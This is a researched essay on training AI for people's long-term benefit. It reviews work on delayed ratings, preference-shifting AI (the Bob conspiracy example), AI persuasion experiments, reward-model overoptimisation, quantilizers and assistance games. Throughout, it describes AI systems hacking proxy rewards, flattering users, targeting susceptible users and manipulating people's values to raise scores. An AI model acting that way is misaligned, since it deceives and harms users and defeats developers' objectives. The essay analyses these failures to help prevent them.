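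The people at greatest risk may be the least likely to choose a coach. Someone whose chatbot has been confirming a delusion for weeks probably doesn't want it to start arguing. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the system could watch for warning signs such as lost sleep, growing distress or repeated requests for reassurance, then point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different mode. This might reach some of those people, but it requires the company to monitor them closely.

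### Asking people later

Measuring outcomes also raises privacy problems, since a company can't learn how a relationship turned out without asking about it or observing it. Anderson and colleagues reply that follow-up can be voluntary and collect as little as possible. They add that the existing alternative, optimising for engagement, also affects people's lives without anyone checking how.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) show one way to do this in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. Their browser extension prompts the user to rate a chatbot conversation after it ends, and again when she opens an email that seems related, such as a booking confirmation. Her browsing history stays on her computer unless she agrees to share the part between the two ratings.

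Eight people used it for two weeks. Of 182 conversations, 71 received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. Participants changed their trust rating 40 times, lowering it 32 times. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy before learning that it no longer existed. The statistical evidence is weak, because trust was the only one of five measures that changed significantly (p = 0.045). More than two thirds of the conversations were about homework.

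The experiment also shows that follow-up can be sparse and skewed. Only 39% of the conversations had a second rating. At that rate, the company comparing two styles of advice would need about 8,000 users to get its 3,200 outcomes. The extension was also better suited to holidays than to relationships, because an email triggered the second rating and a couple can slowly stop speaking without receiving one.

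None of these experiments tested whether training a chatbot on long-term outcomes improves people's lives. Liang and colleagues revealed the result of a purchase within the same session, Kumar and colleagues collected predictions about strangers, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't train a model. Kirk and colleagues ran a month-long trial, but it compared chatbots with different degrees of friendliness, not chatbots trained on later outcomes.

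### When the later rating becomes the target

A delayed rating is still a proxy. If a company trains a chatbot to reduce users' regret, the chatbot could succeed by giving better advice or by persuading people afterwards that things had worked out for the best. Anderson and colleagues would therefore train on several goals, including truthfulness and the user's agency, and set explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. This should help, but only as far as the company can detect manipulation. A chatbot that talks to someone for two months has many opportunities to influence how they rate the result.

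*Learning through Discernment* recommends trusting a user's verdict only when she can check the result. A customer can see whether her television has 8K resolution. But a woman who asks a chatbot about her relationship every few nights may come to see the relationship largely as the chatbot has described it, and she would then rate the outcome from that view.

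## What if the system changes the people it is meant to benefit?

The chatbot may also change the woman's standards for her relationship. Suppose she began by wanting a partner who answers her messages and ends up content with one who doesn't. She would give a high rating whether she had learned that prompt replies matter less than she thought or the chatbot had worn her down.

A system meant to make people wiser can't leave their values alone, as one that books train tickets can, because becoming wiser partly means coming to care about different things. If a developer scores the system by the values people started with, it loses points when they learn to value something else. If the developer scores it by their later approval, it can earn points by making them easier to please. Humanity's extrapolated volition was meant to offer a standard other than these two, but nobody can observe it.

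### Scoring someone who changes

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a single, fixed reward function. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state θ (theta) a person can be in. This state covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same action therefore has several scores, one for each state. The AI's actions can also change θ, as well as the outside world.

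Their main example is Bob, whom an AI can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. Ordinary Bob gives +10 to being left alone and −100 to being exposed. Conspiracy-theorist Bob gives −100 to being left alone and +100 to being exposed. If the AI makes this choice once a day for ten days, the totals are:

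| Whose values count | Leave Bob alone every day | Expose Bob every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 |
| Bob's on each day | 10 × 10 = 100 | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |
| Bob's at the end | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |

The AI leaves Bob alone only under the first rule. Under the second, exposure loses 100 points on the first day, while he is still himself, but produces a net gain if the AI has at least three days. Under the third, it produces a net gain even if the AI has only one day, because the converted Bob scores his own conversion.

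Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems resemble the two rules that convert him. A recommender trained on clicks uses users' preferences at the moment they click, and raters in RLHF judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. The resemblance is loose because it depends on simplifying assumptions about what raters know and when their views change.

If the system scored by Bob's starting values and he had been a conspiracy theorist when training began, it would keep him one and pull him back if he drifted away. This rule also doesn't always stop a system from changing people. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. A system that scored by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would by then score every day at −10.

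A variant of the model isolates the problem of making people easier to please. Suppose the unchanged person gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while the changed person gives 25 and 20. Both versions would rather be left alone. But over ten days, a system scored by the person's values on each day earns 50 points for leaving the person alone and 185 for influencing them every day except the last. The second total is higher because the changed person gives 20 more points to both options. A hedonist might reply that someone who enjoys everything more is better off. That would be a good reply if the points measured enjoyment on a common scale, but a rating from 1 to 5 can't establish that they do.

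Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives, because the rewards of slow manipulation arrive too late to count, but it also creates others. Clickbait gains a click now and reduces the user's trust later, so the incentive to use it is strongest for a system that ignores later effects. Carroll and colleagues compared eight scoring rules. Each one either rewarded influence that seems undesirable in at least one example or was so cautious that it often recommended doing nothing.

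A better formula may not help, because the same scores also fit a case where many people would favour influence. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she gives the nudge −100. Once she has energy, she gives it +100 and wishes the trainer would nudge her whenever she is tired. Any rule that uses only the scores must treat Diana and Bob alike. One could object that the model leaves out relevant information, such as how each change comes about. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this but doubt that developers could collect all of it. The objection still seems right to me, and it suggests looking at the history of a preference as well as its strength.

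### Sour grapes, vampires and future selves

Jon Elster used Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour, to explain adaptive preferences. A process the fox is unaware of adjusts his desires to fit his circumstances. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and with learning from experience. If the fox wants the grapes again once he can reach them, he had only adapted, because a fox who had tasted the grapes and disliked them would still not want them.

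This suggests a test for the woman with the slow correspondent. If she met someone who answered promptly and she immediately preferred him, her contentment was probably an adaptation. A company couldn't easily run this test, and a negative result would be ambiguous, because the effects of manipulation can also last.

Sen and Nussbaum look instead at what people are able to do and be when those people have adapted to deprivation, like the woman kept out of school. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, while Sen resists a single fixed list. But an AI system could change what a person wants without reducing their options. A companion app might make a man much less interested in seeing his friends, even though he is still just as free to see them.

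Some changes are harder to judge because nobody can experience them in advance. Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula invites you to become a vampire. You can find out what becoming a vampire involves, but not what it will be like to be one. In the original version of the story, your friends have already converted and all say it's wonderful, but they now have the preferences of vampires. Excellent ratings from a chatbot's long-term users are similar evidence, because using the chatbot may have changed what those users like.

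Paul calls such experiences transformative when they teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and change what they care about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes these two effects. Tasting durian for the first time teaches you what it tastes like and how much you value it, but probably doesn't change your priorities. Having a child changes them, and other parents can't tell you what it will be like to be you afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* traces part of the idea to Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who argued that big decisions fall outside ordinary rational choice because they tend to transform the person who makes them.

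Richard Pettigrew is more optimistic. He treats a choice for a future self as a problem of combining the views of several people, and proposes a weighted average of the values of one's past, present and future selves. In a simplified version with fixed weights, ordinary Bob has weight w and converted Bob has 1 − w. Exposure then scores 1,000 − 2,000w and leaving him alone scores 1,100w − 1,000, so exposure wins unless ordinary Bob has more than about 65% of the weight.

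A person deciding about their own life might reasonably use such an average, but an AI system that also shapes the later self can exploit it. If the AI could make converted Bob so fanatical that he valued exposure at +1,000 a day instead of +100, ordinary Bob would need about 91% of the weight to prevent the exposure.

### How far can AI change people's minds?

These arguments matter in practice only if AI systems can change what people believe or want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence that they can. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI trying to persuade them. A control group chatted with an AI about something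 non-political.

Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had picked the issues themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

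The AI's advantage on policy opinions seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human's messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People who received more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up, and the feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A developer who used that feeling to measure growing wisdom would reward inaccurate claims as well as accurate ones.

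Most of the persuasive effect faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A separate follow-up found no remaining effect on donations. One conversation with an AI therefore seems unlikely to change a person much in the long term, though these experiments can't show what hundreds of conversations would do.

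These studies also measured opinions about policy, not people's deeper values, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade. That differs from a system that shifts people because it earns reward for doing so. Williams and colleagues found that training on user feedback teaches a chatbot to target susceptible users, but their users were simulated. There is good evidence that AI can change people and that training can reward it for doing so, but none of these studies measured both together in real users over months.

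### Leaving the person out of the score

One proposed solution is to stop rewarding a system for any benefit it gets by changing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, and suggest a person's political beliefs as an example. Their method scores an action by its effects on the reward, excluding effects that pass through the delicate part. It does this by calculating the reward the action would get if the person's beliefs and tastes had developed as they would under some default action.

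Suppose a video service trains its recommender to maximize viewing time. A series about violent crime would add two minutes tonight and, by making the viewer more fearful, another five later in the week. A drama would add three minutes tonight without changing the viewer's tastes. With ordinary training, the recommender would choose the crime series, since it adds seven minutes in total. A path-specific objective leaves out the five minutes that come from fear, so the recommender would choose the drama, three minutes to two.

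Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system with no incentive to change people may still change them as a side effect. If the crime series had added four minutes tonight, the service would have shown it and frightened the viewer anyway. The method is safe only if accidental influence rarely does harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in a similar way, and the fading effects in the persuasion experiments mildly support this.

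The calculation also needs a model of how people would have changed under the default. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't determine the effects, because no experiment can show someone the crime series while letting their fears develop as if they hadn't seen it.

The method still looks worthwhile for a video service, but when the aim is wisdom, the benefit comes through changes to the person. If a student's beliefs counted as delicate, a history tutor trained this way would get no credit for her new understanding. The developer could exempt her knowledge of history, but learning about a famine may change her politics, and the developer would again have to decide which changes should count.

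### Comparison with an unaided life

A related approach, one of eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare, scores each day by the values the person would probably have had by then if the system had done nothing. Bob would have remained himself, so under this rule the system leaves him alone. The rule also avoids locking people into their original views, because the score reflects changes that would have happened without the system, such as growing up, changing jobs or losing their faith.

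This rule doesn't help the would-be poet, however. He would have kept his ambition without the AI, so under the rule the system still pushes him into a life he would hate. A stricter rule forbids the system to alter a person's development at all. That protects him, but it also prohibits the system from teaching him anything that would change his mind.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes letting a system change someone's preferences within limits on how far and how fast they move from the baseline. These limits would help against a system that radicalises users within a week. But they apply to good and bad changes alike, so they would also slow down a chatbot helping someone leave a violent cult.

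The baseline may not be good, or even well defined. Without the chatbot, a lonely teenager might have spent those hours on a forum that taught him to despise women. And if all his friends use chatbots, their views will influence his even if he doesn't use one.

### Agreeing to be changed

People often consent to a process without knowing where it will lead. A student who starts a philosophy degree can't say which of her beliefs will change, but she can agree to reading, argument and criticism. Paul's related suggestion for transformative choices is to ask whether you want to discover who you would become.

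In the model, people have preferences only about outcomes and the AI's actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting them also evaluate the change from one set of preferences to another. This could help distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. If Diana signed up for the trainer on an energetic morning, she agreed to the nudges before the trainer had influenced her, whereas Bob would agree to the conspiracy theories only after the AI had converted him.

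Consent of this kind needs a rule about which methods the system may use. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes that people should be influenced through evidence, demonstration and reasoned argument, not through their psychological weaknesses. That rule excludes flattery and emotional pressure. It would be harder to apply to the AI in the persuasion experiments, which mostly supplied information, some of it false, faster than anyone could check it. The rule would therefore also need to cover accuracy and probably pace. The experiment with shorter, slower messages suggests that limiting pace can reduce an AI's persuasiveness to that of a skilled human.

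Published standards also differ on whether an AI should argue with users. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* counts presenting counterevidence as respectful. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which grades AI assistants on how well they support human agency, deducts points for using unsolicited counterarguments to steer users away from a value they have stated. Because this deduction concerns values, a developer could try to satisfy both standards by challenging users' factual claims and leaving their values alone. But a man who says he values loyalty above everything while covering up his brother's violence may need someone to question that value.

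*Who's in Charge?* looks for cases where an assistant changes a user's moral judgments in ways that don't reflect the user's "authentic values", for example because the user adopts a confident verdict without thinking it through. Such cases are a sensible warning sign, but it may be unclear which values are authentic while someone's values are changing. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers the same difficulty in people whose moral choices shift over time. Developers should give more weight to the later choices if the shift is legitimate, and treat it as noise if it's random. To tell the difference, they need to know what caused the shift, which a record of the choices may not show.

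### Approval from before and after

Carroll and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require anyone to define legitimate influence. A system may act only if every version of the person it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Among the plans that pass, it must choose one that can't be replaced by another passing plan that is better for some versions of the person and worse for none.

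The test blocks Bob's conversion, because ordinary Bob scores it at −1,000 and being left alone at 100. It does allow some influence, as in another example where Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each possible future Taylor prefers their own career, but both agree with present-day Taylor that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either choice.

Unfortunately, the test also forbids nudging Diana, since tired Diana objects. It gives a veto to every version of a person that the system could produce, including versions nobody would want to become. For example, if an AI could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, that version of him could veto teaching Bob as he is now to check his sources. A more capable system could produce more versions of Bob, so it would need the consent of more of them.

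A developer could relax the test by asking only the actual user, once before she starts and again some months later. This would still be much better than asking her only afterwards, because a system couldn't pass just by changing her standards. But her first answer would depend on how someone described the change to her. The woman with the slow correspondent might agree in advance to worry less about his messages and later confirm that she worries less, whether because she had learned something or because she had just given up.

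## Does it help to optimise less?

No rule for scoring a person who changes is fully reliable, so a developer may have to accept a flawed objective and optimise it less. The walking coach helped its user when it suggested a twenty-minute walk, and harmed his knee only after the company trained the coach harder. To stop before it caused harm, the company would have needed to measure optimisation pressure and know roughly how much was too much.

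### Measuring the pressure

The simplest way to put pressure on a chatbot is best-of-n sampling. The chatbot writes n answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the winner. A larger n means more pressure. The usual formula for the drift from the starting model, in KL divergence, is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this gives 1.4 for the best of 10 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Developers therefore estimate the drift by comparing the probabilities that the old and new models assign to the same answers.

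In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used this measure to find out how far a developer can optimise a model before results get worse. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) in place of people. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the answer with the higher gold score was labelled as the better one. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models to score well on the proxies and tracked the gold score.

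The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers fitted these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α represents how much the gold score gains from optimisation, and β how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gold score of 1.25, when KL is 6.25, and returns to its starting value at a KL of 25. For any α and β, the best-of-n curve loses all its gains at four times the KL of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 7.4 times. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation pressure under both methods.

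The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger chatbots gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL. A penalty on KL worked like stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at a given KL, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

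The gold model was trained on people's choices between answers, not on their welfare, so if those people enjoyed flattery, flattery could raise the gold score too. The OpenAI researchers acknowledged that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. In a later chatbot experiment, *Correlated Proxies* also used a large reward model as the true reward, and found that enough optimisation could hack that model as well. Users could therefore start to lose out well before the gold score peaks.

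### How much drift can the data support?

Later work has found similar curves in other settings. Some methods train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons of answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

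The 2022 experiment didn't produce a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, answers vary in true quality along a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the improvement over the starting model is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. With little data, raising K can't help and may lead the system to exploit the proxy's mistakes. The paper therefore recommends letting K grow in line with log(pM).

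Adding data therefore helps only slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data allows about 37% more improvement. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model supported the square-root-of-log pattern, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers a fixed model had already written. They haven't yet tested the rule on human ratings or on a chatbot they trained.

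A company could apply this rule without a gold score, which is an advantage. But M is the number of labels, so 300,000 thumbs-ups only limit how far the proxy departs from thumbs-ups. The rule would have given OpenAI no reason to distrust the ratings behind the update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

### Stopping before the decline

Karwowski and colleagues use the geometry of reinforcement learning to derive a rule for when to stop training. Total reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of possible policies. That space is a solid with flat faces. Training initially moves the policy in the proxy reward's direction, but when the policy reaches a face it has to move along that face, and this new direction may reduce the true reward.

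Suppose the developer knows that the true reward points within an angle θ of the proxy. If training is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, the angle to the true reward is at most φ + θ. The true reward can't fall while that total is below 90°, which is the same as requiring

cos φ > sin θ

The left-hand side is the proxy score's rate of increase per unit of movement, as a fraction of its fastest possible rate. The developer can measure this during training. Training should stop when the fraction drops below 50% if θ is 30°, or below 87% if θ is 60°.

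This rule prevented every decline in the researchers' artificial worlds. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of world, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward might fall, even if most would still rise. Without the rule, true reward declined in only about a fifth of the experiments, so in most cases the developer would have given up reward for protection that wasn't needed. If the true reward lies outside the assumed angle, stopping early may, in the worst case, do no better than ordinary training. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgment, and recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

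### Choosing from the top tenth

Another approach is to limit how unusual the system's choices can be. *New paper* (2015), from the AI safety institute MIRI, announced such a design by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The announcement gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts with a trusted range of behaviour, such as the plans human traders would make. It ranks these plans by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q.

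If D(a) is how often the traders would choose plan a, a quantilizer chooses it with probability at most D(a)/q. With q = 0.1, any disaster is therefore at most ten times as likely as it would be if a trader chose the plan.

Suppose one plan in 10,000 would cause a crash that costs other people $1 billion. Averaged over all the traders' plans, this hidden cost is $0.1 million per plan. The following table shows the resulting guarantees with made-up profits:

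| Plans the system picks from | Average profit | Highest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | $2m | $0.1m | $1.9m |
| Top 10% | $5m | $1m | $4m |
| Top 1% | $7m | $10m | −$3m |

A system that always took the most profitable plan might cause the crash every time. Picking from the top 10% of plans more than doubles the guaranteed result, but picking from the top 1% removes any guarantee of benefit. To choose this percentage, q, well, the developer needs to know an upper limit on how much hidden harm the traders already do.

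*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no strategy has a better guarantee than quantilization under two conditions. The developer must know this limit, and must know that the effects missing from the proxy have a maximum benefit but no maximum harm. If those effects could also be arbitrarily good, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

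The bound also covers only a single choice. If a chatbot picks each of ten messages from its top tenth, a particular harmful conversation can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. Keeping the limit at ten for the whole conversation would mean choosing between complete conversations in advance, which is impossible when a person is writing half the messages.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but the proxy was how far it leaned forward. A system trained to maximise the proxy leaned over and fell. Quantilizers beat the maximisers on all three tasks. Only the strictest quantilizer, which imitated the top 1% of demonstrations, substantially beat imitation of all the demonstrations, and it did so only on the hopping task. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

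One contributor to a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Best-of-n sampling approximates a quantilizer for single answers, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as before. Picking the best of ten answers is therefore fairly cautious, but picking the best of 60,000 offers almost no protection against rare disasters.

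### Staying close to known behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* argues for replacing KL in the usual penalty on drift with a different measure, the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1

Suppose a starting model gives a particular answer once in a million times, and the trained model gives it 1% of the time. That answer adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence of the trained model from the starting model, but about 100 to the chi-squared divergence. A chi-squared penalty would therefore discourage the kind of exploit that heavy-tailed errors make possible, where a model gets a huge reward from a very rare answer while barely increasing the KL divergence.

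The paper also changes the penalty to compare how often the trained and starting policies reach each situation, as well as what they do there. Comparing actions alone can miss harmful changes. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A trained policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step acted much like the starting policy, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. For single chatbot answers, the new comparison is equivalent to comparing actions alone, but the two can differ over a long conversation.

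If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, the paper proves that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

with each gain in standard deviations of its own reward. Suppose r is 0.8. If training raises the proxy by 0.9 with a chi-squared of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.38. If training continues until the proxy gain is 1.5 and chi-squared is 9, the true reward could fall by as much as 0.38 according to the bound.

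The researchers compared several penalties with no penalty, and with training on the true reward where possible. Higher numbers are better:

| Task | Starting policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
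| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

In the traffic task, the unpenalised system raised average speed by blocking the on-ramps, so cars on the motorway moved freely while others waited indefinitely. Penalties prevented collapses like this in all four tasks. For the chatbot, chi-squared did only slightly better than KL. Its large advantage for glucose comes mostly from comparing situations as well as actions, since a KL penalty that also compared both scored −48.9, almost as good as chi-squared.

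These results are encouraging, but they show each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers found using the true reward. A developer who can't see the true reward would need another way to set the strength. The theory includes a formula for it, but that requires r.

### Preparing for the worst

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a system to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. Their guarantee is

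true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

In the example with a proxy gain of 0.9 and a chi-squared of 1, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.38 to 0.46. However, the two guarantees reach zero at the same point, so the new formula doesn't make any more drift provably safe. Across five simulated tasks, the method had better worst-case results than the one in *Correlated Proxies*. A variant for rewards built from known features shows developers which features would do the most damage if they were wrong in the proxy.

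Liu and colleagues acknowledge that correlation places no limit on the true reward in situations the starting policy never reaches. The guarantee therefore covers only systems that stay out of those situations.

A system can also treat disagreement about reward as a warning. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) trains several estimators of future reward and collects ratings from three simulated annotators. When the estimators or annotators disagree about an action, the system gives that action's reward less weight. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in small grid worlds.

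The method assumes that reward models disagree widely when their errors are large. That is plausible for a strange phrase that one model overrates, but much less plausible for flattery. People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues tended to rate endorsement above criticism, and reward models trained on such ratings would probably all learn to do the same. They would then agree on scores that are too high for flattering answers, and this agreement would make the scores look reliable.

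### What the developer still has to know

Each method replaces the question of what people want with the easier question of how wrong the proxy might be, but answering that still requires information about the true objective. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026), for example, a simulated robot can take dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and its sensor can't tell the difference. When trained on the sensor alone, the robot never delivered dirt to the bin. When it was penalised for hiding or abandoning dirt, it delivered two of the four pieces and hid none.

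Osei proves that the sensor score equals the dirt delivered plus the penalised acts, so limiting those acts guarantees real cleaning. But this works because Osei built the world and knew every way to cheat in it. To get the same guarantee for a chatbot, a company would have to list every way it might please people without helping them, and a company that could do that would have little need for the guarantee.

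The correlation r is easier to estimate, because it describes the starting policy. A company could ask 1,000 users of its current chatbot how things had turned out six months later, and compare their answers with the reward model's scores. If the correlation were 0.3, the theorem would guarantee an improvement only if the proxy gain reached at least 95% of its maximum possible value, the square root of chi-squared. Few real training runs are likely to be that efficient. The follow-up would still be useful, mainly because the company would learn how little it could trust its proxy.

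Marklund and colleagues' result that some amount of pressure can help doesn't solve this problem either, since it doesn't say how much.

Depending on the starting policy also limits how much these methods can help. In the pandemic task, the chi-squared penalty in the table achieved only 11% of the improvement available from training on the true reward, compared with 86% in the glucose task. If the starting policy finds a cure for a disease once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will find it at most once in 100,000. The limit matters less for everyday advice, because the best tenth of what thoughtful people say is already very good.

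The starting policy also has to be safe. The leading chatbots that Kumar and colleagues tested reassure nearly everyone who asks for advice, and penalising a model for drifting from one of them would partly preserve that habit.

### Would companies accept the cost?

Companies already accept some limits on optimisation when these improve their products. *Correlated Proxies* calls the KL penalty the industry standard for RLHF, and notes that without enough restraint chatbots eventually produce nonsense. Companies have a commercial reason to stop optimising before that happens, because customers don't want a chatbot that produces nonsense.

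That incentive is weaker when the product still looks good. Suppose users' approval peaks at a KL of 10 and their long-term benefit peaks at 4. A company that stopped at 4 would lose every A/B test to a competitor that stopped at 10. Facebook and OpenAI both put measured approval or engagement ahead of warnings, Facebook in handling its reshare boost and OpenAI in releasing the flattering update, but neither case isolates the effect of competition. The closest evidence is that Facebook adopted the interaction score partly because it feared losing users.

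Companies may lose less than they expect by optimising less for engagement. In experiments by Piccardi and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues, reordering feeds barely changed how long people spent on the sites. Neither experiment shows whether users would eventually have moved to a more engaging rival.

These methods are harder to reconcile with demand for new capabilities. A developer who wants a model to solve problems that its starting version almost never solves has to make rare behaviour common, and a quantilizer or a chi-squared penalty prevents that. A company could accept that limit for a chatbot that gives relationship advice but reject it for a system meant to discover drugs.

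## Does it help if the system is unsure what its objective is?

Weaker optimisation doesn't change the score. The walking coach still tries to increase step counts, but less hard. A developer could instead build a system that treats its score as evidence of what people want, and looks for more evidence in what they do. A coach built this way is unsure what the man with the sore knee wants, so when he ignores a reminder, it treats that as information about his wishes, whereas a coach trained only on step counts treats it as an obstacle to get round.

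The best-known proposal of this kind comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) restates its principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward,

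R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ represents what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot starts with only a prior, which is a probability for each value that θ might have, and updates it by watching the person. The best pair of strategies earns the highest total reward on average, with later rewards counting for less.

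The robot serves the person's desires without adopting them. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for that person, not to want coffee for itself.

Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person benefits from teaching and the robot from learning. In one example, a person makes two office supplies, then a robot makes many more. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot can make 90 of either or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore gives up 0.02 on her own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's.

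*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's beliefs affect the person's best strategy, because they affect what the robot will do. Similarly, asking a question is worthwhile when the answer might change the robot's plan enough to justify the short time it takes to ask. RLHF usually gives a chatbot no such reason to ask, because the reward model is finished before the chatbot trains against it.

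### Reading a stated objective as evidence

People also give systems explicit objectives, like the coach's step count. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a system should treat such an objective as an observation about what its designer wants, made with particular situations in mind. If r̃ is the reward the designer wrote down and r is the true one, then by Bayes' rule

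P(r | r̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r) × P(r)

The first term on the right is high if pursuing r̃ in the training environment would have produced good results according to r. The second is the prior.

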